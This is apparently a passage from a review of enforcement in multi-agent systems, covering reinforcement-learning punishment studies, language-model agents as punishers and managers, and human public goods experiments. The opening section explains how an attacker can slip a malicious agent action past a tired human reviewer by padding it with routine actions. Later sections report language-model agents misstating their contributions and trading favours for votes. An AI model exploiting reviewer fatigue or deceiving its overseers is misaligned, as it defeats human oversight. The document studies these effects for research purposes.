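Detectors often pass suspicious cases to a person, who can review only a limited number carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying a program. A software guard scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and refers the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

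| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that refers too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones through, but referring too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews and the guard referred 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard referred only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 routine actions to reach the same chance.

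Turan assumed the decline in reliability and did not measure fatigue in real people. The peak in safety follows directly from that assumption. The test actions were also deliberately difficult, which partly explains why so many dangerous ones got through even at the best setting.

The simulation varies one reviewer's workload, not the number of enforcers. Extra detectors that all report to the same person would add to that workload, but extra reviewers could reduce it. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through a list of 125, by Turan's formula a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews and reads the whole list would miss about 52% of them. Two such reviewers would together miss about 38% if both read everything, because both would be tired for most of the list, and about 23% if each read half.

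## Agents that learn to enforce and comply by trial and error

Most of the artificial enforcers described so far follow rules that a designer wrote. Agents can instead use reinforcement learning to work out whether to break a norm and whether to punish others that break it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. It then adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its objective is the total

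*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. What works for one of them keeps changing, because the others are changing too.

Researchers usually model punishment as an extra action that lowers the rewards of both the punisher and the target. Agents tend to learn not to use it. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it punishes at random and loses reward each time. Any benefit comes much later, when the target behaves better, and the whole group shares it. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37% of its value, and the agent cannot easily tell which of its last 100 actions produced it. Once agents stop punishing,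 none of them has a reason to learn to comply.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) showed that whether agents learned to cooperate depended heavily on the immediate reward for punishing defectors. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma and lost 10 points each time they punished. When punishing a defector earned 7 points back, a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all of them ended in defection. When it earned 12 points back, a net gain of 2, all of them learned to cooperate. Public reputations and a free choice of partners did not produce cooperation when punishing led to a net loss.

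### Building in a boycott

An early design avoided the problem by giving agents no punishing action at all. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated five agents picking apples on a grid. The rule was to take no more than three apples at a time, so that the trees would survive. Four agents always complied, and the fifth took up to five. A detector identified the offender by counting apples, and the compliant agents trained on an altered reward:

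altered reward = own apples − *B* × average apples of detected offenders.

The larger *B* is, the more of its own apples an agent will give up to keep apples from the offender, for instance by picking the ones the offender is likely to want. When all five agents complied, each collected about 985 apples per run.

| Strength of boycott (*B*) | Offender's apples | Apples of each compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
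| 0 | 1,063 | 976 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 |
| 1 | 892 | 950 |
| 2 | 818 | 910 |

Breaking the rule gained the offender 79 apples when there was no boycott and lost it 93 when *B* was 1. In a second experiment, the offender could pick apples twice as fast as the others, and *B* had to reach 1.5 before breaking the rule became unprofitable.

Each compliant agent lost 27 apples by boycotting when *B* was 1 and 66 when it was 2. An agent rewarded only for apples would presumably leave the boycotting to the other three. Sun and colleagues' agents did not, because their altered reward was higher when the offender did badly. The offender's behaviour was fixed, so the experiment shows that a self-interested agent would be better off complying, but not how quickly it would learn to comply.

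### Practising on silly rules

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to punish. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. Agents could also fire a beam that took 35 points from the agent it hit and 20 from the agent that fired it.

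In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the others could see, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Without the taboo, populations never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the berry. With the taboo, they learned in a particular order:

1. They stopped hitting agents that had done nothing wrong.
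2. They got better at hitting agents that had broken the taboo.
3. They ate fewer taboo berries.

Compliance came last because agents cannot learn to avoid a punishment until others deliver it reliably.

Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a taboo on a second, harmless berry. Agents broke the rules more often at first, but later they ate fewer taboo berries than agents with only one taboo, even though twice as many kinds of berry were forbidden. This is probably because the extra violations gave punishers more targets to practise on and offenders more experience of being punished. Some populations with one taboo also relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but none with two did.

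The silly rule led to extra punishment, and each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, while each unjustified one lowered it by 55. Groups with the silly rule earned more in total only in the middle of training, when the benefit of faster learning outweighed these losses. A warehouse owner could try something similar by training enforcers on a harmless rule about how to format entries, then dropping the rule. Köster and colleagues did not test whether enforcers would stay accurate after the rule was dropped.

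### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry game, the program decided who had broken a rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents work this out from one another's behaviour. As before, an agent could punish others by zapping them with a beam. The design has three parts:

- A public record lists every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, what the first agent saw at the time, and whether it fired.
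- Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a small program that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation.
- An agent that zaps another receives a bonus if its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large if it does not.

The researchers tested this in two games. In the first, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by agreeing on one colour. But half the agents preferred red and half green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the second, agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution so that apples would grow.

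Groups with classifiers earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learners. They zapped about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from choosing better targets. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million of 500 million steps.

A group can also learn a poor norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishing reinforced themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after a set time. Otherwise the early gains faded, possibly because agents forgot how to judge a violation that no longer happened. Similarly, Axelrod's norms were vulnerable because vengefulness drifted when there was nothing to punish.

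Agents can learn to punish just for the bonus. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried the method in a game where two agents collect coins. Both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins.

### Victims, outsiders or both

Dasgupta and Musolesi compared punishment by victims with punishment by outsiders. They used the version in which a punisher gained 2 points for punishing a defector and lost 10 for punishing a cooperator. Populations of five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

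| Who could punish a player | Final cooperation | Speed of learning | Final total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner | Lowest | Slowest | Highest |
| An outsider | Higher | Faster | In between |
| Both | Highest | Fastest | Lowest |

When only partners could punish, they often punished cooperators at first, which gave agents little reason to cooperate. Defection stayed common until about episode 350. By then the agents had learned to punish only defectors, and they punished less as defectors became rare. About a tenth of players continued to defect.

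Outsiders punished more accurately at the start, so cooperation rose sooner, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became scarce before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators. Fast compliance therefore left the enforcers short of practice, which is the problem silly rules are meant to fix. Populations with both kinds of punisher cooperated the most but earned the least, because each encounter offered twice as many chances to punish a cooperator.

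In some runs, agents could also choose partners by reputation, a public score that rose when they cooperated or punished a defector and fell when they defected or punished a cooperator. Choosing partners this way made cooperation more common and steadier where partners did the punishing. It slightly slowed learning in the other two arrangements, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. When agents had reputations but could neither punish nor choose partners, they all ended up defecting.

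The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of who can punish, because agents could see reputations while playing if outsiders could punish, but not if only partners could. The researchers gave each arrangement the information that suited it best. The results also assume that somebody provides the 12-point reward for each justified punishment.

### Penalties that nobody has to choose

Recent designs often leave agents no choice about whether to punish. *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each played the public goods game in five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator put 1 point into each pool, which the program multiplied by *r*. A defector lost *p* points for every cooperating neighbour, up to four. The program imposed this penalty automatically, without deducting points from the neighbours.

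A cooperator pays in 5 points and gets *r* of them back, so without a penalty cooperation is worthwhile only if *r* is above 5. With *n* cooperating neighbours, it is worthwhile if

*r* + *p* × *n* > 5.

When *r* is 4.3 and *p* is 0.5, two cooperating neighbours are enough. In one run with these values, half the agents defected at the start, and all were cooperating after about 20 rounds of training. Without the penalty, all were defecting by about round 100. Across 50 runs, general defection gave way to general cooperation as *r* rose from 4.0 to 4.3.

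Very strong penalties gave erratic results. With *p* at 1.1, everyone cooperated when *r* was 3.0 and nobody did when it was 3.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to excessive punishment distorting the payoffs. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because two cooperating neighbours make cooperation worthwhile at either value of *r*, while a defector surrounded by defectors incurs no penalty. Widespread cooperation and widespread defection can therefore both persist, and small random differences early in training may determine which one occurs.

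In Tang and colleagues' method, agents punish according to a formula. Each agent first learns which actions by others would hurt it most, and punishes the most harmful ones hardest. It punishes less often if its earlier punishments have not reduced the harm. In four games, groups using this method earned more than groups of ordinary learners that could also punish.

Identifying harmful actions mattered most. In a game where agents gathered berries, groups earned 439 points with a trained detector of harmful actions and 61 with an untrained one. Reducing futile punishment made almost no difference among learners, which soon complied anyway. Against a scripted opponent that never cooperated, it saved the punisher points but left the opponent free to continue.

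Agents that have finished training may not respond to punishment either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 2,048 trained pricing agents facing a scripted opponent that cooperated by keeping prices high. If an agent undercut it, the opponent stopped cooperating for good. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it, and they never cooperated again. This is probably because their training had not taught them what such an opponent would do. An owner who adds enforcers to a system of trained agents may therefore need to let the agents keep learning.

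### Changing the number of enforcers

None of these studies varied the share of enforcers while keeping everything else the same. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, compared groups in which every agent had a classifier with groups in which none did.

Sun and colleagues came closest, in an experiment with ten agents and a *B* of 2. Eight agents always complied and boycotted offenders, and the researchers tested every combination of complying and offending for the other two.

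| Compliant agents | Offenders | Apples per offender, no boycott | Apples per offender, boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 935 | 481 |
| 8 | 2 | 844 | 678 |

A lone offender lost 454 apples to the boycott, but when two agents offended, each lost only 166. An agent that complied while the other offended collected 683 apples, just 5 more than if it had offended too. A third offender might have made offending profitable again, much as each new rebel makes rebellion safer in Epstein's model. But because an agent that stops complying also stops boycotting, the experiment cannot separate the effects of having fewer enforcers and more offenders. Sun and colleagues assumed that at least 80% of agents comply and left the minimum share of compliant agents as an open question.

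When Dasgupta and Musolesi let both partners and outsiders punish, each player had two possible punishers instead of one. Agents learned to cooperate sooner but earned less, which resembles Kamei's results with students. Populations of 5 to 30 agents learned at similar rates, but larger populations did not give each player more possible punishers, so this result is little evidence about the effect of adding enforcers.

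Köster and colleagues varied the number of players from six to ten. The benefit of the silly rule tended to grow with the number of players but was largest with eight. Every player could both offend and punish, so this peak does not show that eight enforcers are better than ten.

Tang and colleagues include the number of punishers in their mathematical analysis. In their public goods game, five agents share a pool that triples, so an agent that contributes 1 point loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a free-rider *δ* points, contributing is worthwhile when 4*δ* is more than 0.4, which means *δ* must be above 0.1. A single punisher would need a fine above 0.4. In simulations with all four punishing, cooperation became complete at every tested cost of punishing only when *δ* was at least 0.3, so learners needed a clearer incentive than the calculated minimum.

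Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving classifiers to 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 of the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, then measuring how many steps each group takes to settle on one colour and how much reward it earns.

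## Language-model agents as punishers and as targets

Unlike a reinforcement learner, which starts out knowing nothing about punishment, a language-model agent has learned from text full of rules, offences and penalties, so it can punish a violation the first time it encounters one. It may still punish the wrong agents or punish too harshly, and the agents it punishes may not change their behaviour.

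### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether language models would pay to punish unfairness that did not affect them. They adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's sharing game. Two players had earned 30 points together, and the first proposed either an equal split or one in their own favour, from 16:14 to 20:10. An outsider with 10 points could accept the split or pay a set price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Six splits and ten prices made 60 trials, each with a new pair of players.

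The outsiders were 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers ran 1,017 copies of each model and gave each copy the age, gender and personality scores of one of the people.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as the price rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between the equal split and 16:14, then stayed high however unequal the split became. Price influenced the models less than it influenced people. The two reasoning models responded more to price than DeepSeek-V3 did, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing was more expensive.

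Suppose the first player keeps 16 points and gives the second player 14, and the outsider must give up 9 of its 10 points to punish the first player. Punishment takes all 16 points from a player who kept one too many, and the second player gains nothing. Their combined total falls from 40 points to 15. The game offered no milder penalty, so an outsider that objected to the split could only impose this one or do nothing. A warehouse enforcer that reasoned the same way would shut an agent out for miscounting by one.

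Liu and colleagues suggest that models may enforce fairness so rigidly because they have nothing at stake. But people also had very little at stake, since 10 points were worth 0.1 yuan, and they still punished less as the price of punishing rose.

The instructions also encouraged punishment by asking each outsider, before it decided, to rate how pleasant or unpleasant its emotions were and how strong. Without this request, people and models both punished less, and the change was largest in GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that asking about feelings right after an unfair split signals that the unfairness is what matters in the task.

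Owners of language-model enforcers may therefore have more trouble restraining punishment than finding agents willing to punish. But in the game, agents were shown the offence and had to decide how to respond. In Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams, agents had to look for problems themselves, and often didn't.

### Rules that groups write for themselves

Agents that readily punish when a game offers the option may not write punishment into their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents wrote their own rules. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Ten groups played a public goods game, ten gathered resources on a grid and ten traded goods. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rule changes, and the group adopted those that won a majority vote. A program called the overseer also removed the worst-performing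 agent every ten turns.

None of the 30 groups adopted costly peer punishment, but 29 adopted penalties for a central authority to apply, such as a 5% cut in an agent's share of resources. No such authority existed. The overseer only removed agents, and the rules were text that each agent could follow or ignore.

Niranjani and colleagues argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. The figure of 30 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only the ten public goods groups had an action designed for punishment. Each token an agent spent on it took 3 from the target. Agents on the grid could attack or steal, and traders could do little more than refuse a deal. The public goods players also had a selfish reason to avoid a rule for sanctioning members, because the overseer removed whoever had the least wealth, and spending tokens on punishment could bring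 an agent closer to removal.

The researchers compared these groups with others that received rules from an evolutionary search. The search started from a blank list, had a language model write variations, tried each one in the simulation and kept the best. For the public goods game it produced three rules:

- Contribute all 10 tokens every round.
- Spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, at most once a round.
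- Announce each round that you will contribute 10.

Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure of stability that could reach about 0.6. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups without rules scored 0.34.

Acts of punishment probably explain little of this result. The score deducts tokens spent on punishing, and that deduction was zero in every public goods run. Either the threat of punishment was enough or the agents obeyed the instruction to contribute 10. Running the same rules without that instruction would show which explanation is right.

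Following the evolved rules became a disadvantage when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank to three-quarters of what players put in. Contributing now destroyed value, but groups with the evolved rules kept contributing and scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for groups without rules and 0.54 for groups that wrote their own.

### When a punishment stage lowers contributions

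*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human data from a public goods game in which the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3 tokens to about 15, out of a possible 20. Teo ran the same game with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Four agents played ten rounds, and after each round they could each assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

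| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

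Contributions fell slightly at every size. Three of the models punished generous members most, which gives agents a reason to contribute less. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so revenge, which sometimes leads people to punish generous members, does not explain this pattern. Teo warns that the choice of targets was unstable and changed with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' replies recorded "no punishment" whenever it could not interpret a reply, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

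Contributions did not rise with the largest model, and poor targeting cannot explain this, because the model punished low contributors. Each extra token a member contributed lost it 0.6 tokens but reduced its punishment by about a quarter of a point, which saved it about 0.75 tokens at 3 tokens a point. Punishment had therefore made contributing slightly profitable.

The small falls in contributions under punishment are less certain than the absence of a large rise. When Teo called the penalty a "fee" instead of a "deduction", the 7-billion-parameter model's final contribution was 16.0 tokens, slightly higher than without punishment. No wording produced a gain close to the 12 tokens seen in people, at any model size.

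*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters on nearly the same game. Nine produced enough data to compare final contributions with and without punishment. In four of these, the option to punish lowered contributions significantly, in one case by 53% of the 20-point endowment. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two models that never punished. This correlation may mean that punishment drove contributions down, but agents may also have punished more because contributions were falling.

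Many of these groups needed little enforcement. Without punishment, human players' contributions usually fall to about 15% of the endowment by the last round, so there are many free-riders to deter. But four of Bin Tareaf's models still contributed at least 97% in the last round. In groups like these, almost any punishment falls on a cooperator, as it did when Kamei's outsiders punished pairs of players who had both cooperated. Teo's groups had more room to improve, especially those with the 32-billion-parameter model, which contributed only 8 of 20 tokens.

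Seemingly trivial choices can have larger effects than these. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in the instructions for a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A two-token change in one family of models is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

### Managers with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Only one of them, the manager, could punish. The manager could see what each agent had contributed, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 3.

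Seyedin and colleagues tested six commercial models. Without a manager or any messages between agents, four of them cooperated most of the time, but Grok 3 cooperated only 16% of the time and Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok cooperated every time and Qwen 56–76% of the time, depending on how the group chose its manager. They conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate.

The groups with managers could also send messages, however, and a separate experiment shows how much the messages achieved without a manager.

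| Arrangement | Grok cooperates | Qwen cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% (4.5% in a second experiment) | 0% in both |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the agents talk. The manager added 5 points for Grok, and its effect for Qwen ranged from a small loss to a gain of 14 points. Results also varied between experiments that should have been identical. Without messages or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. The measure of cooperation is also generous, since it counts any contribution above zero. Qwen agents that could talk but had no manager contributed fewer than 6 of their 20 tokens on average.

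Mixed groups provide a fairer test because their agents could send messages with or without a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the mixture that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the five that included it cooperated only 80.5% to 90% of the time. In unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. A manager therefore seems useful when a group contains more free-riders than its other members can influence, although each unmanaged mixture had only two runs.

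In another experiment, a manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. Qwen workers cooperated 91–95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, and these managers spent nothing on punishments or rewards. This result is consistent with perfect deterrence, but also with the manager's messages and its own contributions having persuaded the workers. The choice of manager mattered more for the size of contributions. Claude workers gave 10 tokens each round under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under Grok.

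Seyedin and colleagues also varied how much agents learned about punishments. By default, everyone saw whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In a second version only the target saw this, and in a third the target saw that it had lost tokens but not who had taken them or why. They counted how often agents promised one contribution and made a substantially different one. Grok's rate rose from zero by default to 2.6% in the second version and 4.3% in the third, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.6% and 2.0%. GPT-4o's rose from zero by default to 2.4% in the third version. Qwen's rate was about 21% even by default, and making punishments anonymous did not change it.

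These changes are small and come from a handful of runs, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences of a few points. Still, the results suggest that some agents are more honest when punishment is public. The Qwen results show that a manager can raise contributions without making an agent truthful about them, so an enforcer should check what agents do rather than rely on their reports.

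Elections were a poor check on managers. Groups running on a single model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents offered private favours in return for votes when the job paid 5 tokens a round, but not when it was unpaid.

### A marketplace and a shared lake

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in one setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so they had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, the researchers began adding saboteurs that always cheated, and there were 16 of them in the last 50 rounds.

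The table shows the average benefit per honest agent, summed over the rounds.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator completes trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
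| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The most successful arrangement was the mediator, a program that carried out a trade if both sides handed it over, so that neither could cheat. This is a form of regimentation rather than punishment. The mediator was free to use, and agents chose it for 58% of trades. Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with language-model agents that spread rumours about honest traders. The most damaging of six versions reduced the total by 13%, to 1,350, which was still higher than the regulator's total against the simple saboteurs.

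The regulator watched for frequent cheating, low production and repeated attacks on the same partner. It responded with a warning, then three increasing fines, then a three-round suspension. Until the saboteurs arrived, the regulated group did no better than the group with only messages. The saboteurs were programmed to cheat, so fines could not deter them. Any real advantage must have come mainly from suspending them from the market, though some honest agents may also have behaved better under supervision.

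Peer punishment came last. In the first 50 rounds, before there were any saboteurs, its agents earned 41% less than the group with only messages. Ng and Shen attribute peer punishment's poor result to second-order free-riding, but if agents had left the punishing to one another, they would have done about as well as the messages-only group. Too much punishment is a likelier cause, since each point spent on it destroyed another 3, or agents may have traded less for fear of being punished. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so smaller gaps, such as the 79 points between the regulator and messages only, could be due to chance.

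*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities that fished from one lake. The agents had to catch enough to avoid starving without using up the fish. They decided how hard to fish and whether to give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. They could also see how well others were doing and vote on a norm for the group. Nobody told them how their choices would affect their long-run results.

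Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off only in simulations of simple programs that followed fixed rules, and cooperation collapsed soon afterwards. Their language-model communities always had the option to punish, so the results cannot show whether punishment helped them. In those communities, the researchers instead removed the vote, the information about successful neighbours, or both. Communities lasted an average of 16 rounds without either, 18 with the information alone and 27 with the vote alone. An agreed norm may have helped because agents knew what they should do and punishers knew what to punish. Sarkar and colleagues gave this role to institutions that classify behaviour.

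How long communities lasted also depended on the model. When fish were plentiful, communities running on DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while those on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds.

### Why sanctions change some agents' behaviour and not others'

An agent can learn from a penalty only if it knows what the penalty was for. When Teo's agents chose a contribution, their instructions listed everyone's past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but did not mention punishment. At most, an agent would have noticed that it had earned less than expected. This could explain why even the 32-billion model's well-aimed punishment had no effect. Workers in Seyedin and colleagues' game were told that a manager could punish them, and they could see the full history of the game. Teo could test this explanation by adding one line to the history, such as "you lost 6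 tokens because you contributed less than the others".

That line might not be enough, because Teo's agents hardly adapted to what happened during a game. People contribute less as they see others free-riding, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. An agent that sticks to its first-round contribution will not respond to a later penalty.

For a fine in game tokens to matter to a language-model agent, the agent's goal must also depend on how many tokens it has. Suspension and removal work whatever the agent's goal. Seyedin and colleagues told workers to maximise their own earnings, and Ng and Shen gave their traders a similar goal. The neutral instructions in Teo's punishment test asked agents to choose a contribution without saying what they should try to achieve.

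Punishment by a single authority looked better than punishment by peers in these studies, and one reason may be that the authority could do less damage. In Teo's game, four agents could each assign 10 points to three others, enough to destroy 360 tokens a round. The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' study could take at most 30 tokens a round from the whole group. A regulator that follows fixed rules is also less likely to punish cooperators by mistake. In the marketplace, one regulator did far better than a population in which anyone could punish, so the number of potential punishers mattered less than how they chose their targets and how much damage they could do. None of these studies varied the number of enforcers alone.

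More capable models may be better at punishing without being more obedient when they can be punished. Of Teo's models, only the 32-billion-parameter one clearly aimed its punishments at free-riders, and the reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' game took more account of the cost of punishing. But Ng and Shen cite a 2025 study of public goods games with costly sanctions, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which ordinary language models contributed 69–94% and reasoning models only 27–63%. The reasoning models worked out that free-riding benefited them.

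The two studies in which punishment lowered contributions used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The only reasoning model in Bin Tareaf's benchmark produced too few public goods runs to use. Seyedin and colleagues tested more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even these are well behind the strongest available in December 2026. Stronger models might understand a threat better, and might also notice sooner when nobody is likely to carry it out.

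## When the enforcement mechanism is abused

An agent that can punish offenders can also punish agents that did nothing wrong, and may do so on purpose, perhaps for revenge or to get rid of a competitor. People have misused punishment in laboratory games for decades, and language-model agents have now misused a system for reporting violations in a similar way.

### Punishing people who cooperate

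In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each player had 20 tokens a round. The researchers called a punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

Students punished free-riders by broadly similar amounts everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied widely. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free-riders.

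| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Free-riders in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because they expected to be punished even if they contributed more.

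Misdirected ("antisocial") punishment seems to do more harm than punishing free-riders does good. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups that had started at the same level, each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower, while each extra point of punishment for free-riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. These are correlations, and poor cooperation may partly cause antisocial punishment. If the effects are causal, one point of antisocial punishment cancels out about three or four points of punishment for free-riders.

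The most likely motive was revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess it was a high contributor. Across the 16 cities, students who had just lost tokens to punishment spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round. Some may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others. A player who spends one token to make another lose three gains two tokens relative to that player, whatever the other player has done. Software agents may not resent being punished, but many compete for rank or market share, so the motive of getting ahead could apply to them.

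### Retaliating against punishers

In most of these games, players cannot retaliate against those who punish them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players could pay to punish their punishers in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment.

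*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an early version of the study, gives more detail on players who met new partners every round. They punished 136 times out of a possible 1,080. More than half of those who retaliated assigned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13% assigned more. Average contributions were 3.6 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 3.8 with punishment and retaliation. In a control session where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised contributions far more, from 6.9 tokens to 10.4, although that session had only 12 players and they contributed more from the start.

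Retaliation also does little to correct bad punishers. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, repeated the game with 336 students, some of whom decided in teams of three. Players who had punished a below-average contributor lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation, and antisocial punishers lost 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teams' chat logs showed that people retaliated out of emotion. Nikiforakis attributes retaliation partly to strategy, and an agent without emotions could still retaliate to discourage the next punishment.

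*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* describes a 2014 experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues in which the threat of retaliation also greatly reduced punishment by third parties. The paper's own experiment, with 192 students, was more encouraging. Groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and each player kept the same number, so everyone could trace who had done what. Contributions rose when punishers could tell the target how much to give and why, or when anyone who retaliated had to write a message to their target. Contributions in these conditions were no lower than in earlier experiments without retaliation, although comparing separate experiments gives only weak evidence.

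An artificial enforcer could similarly attach a reason to every fine. Retaliation is less of a risk for it if the owner pays for its work and agents cannot take its credits. But agents may be able to file complaints against it, and if the owner acted on those complaints without checking them, offenders could use them to get the enforcer removed.

### Enforcers that take bribes

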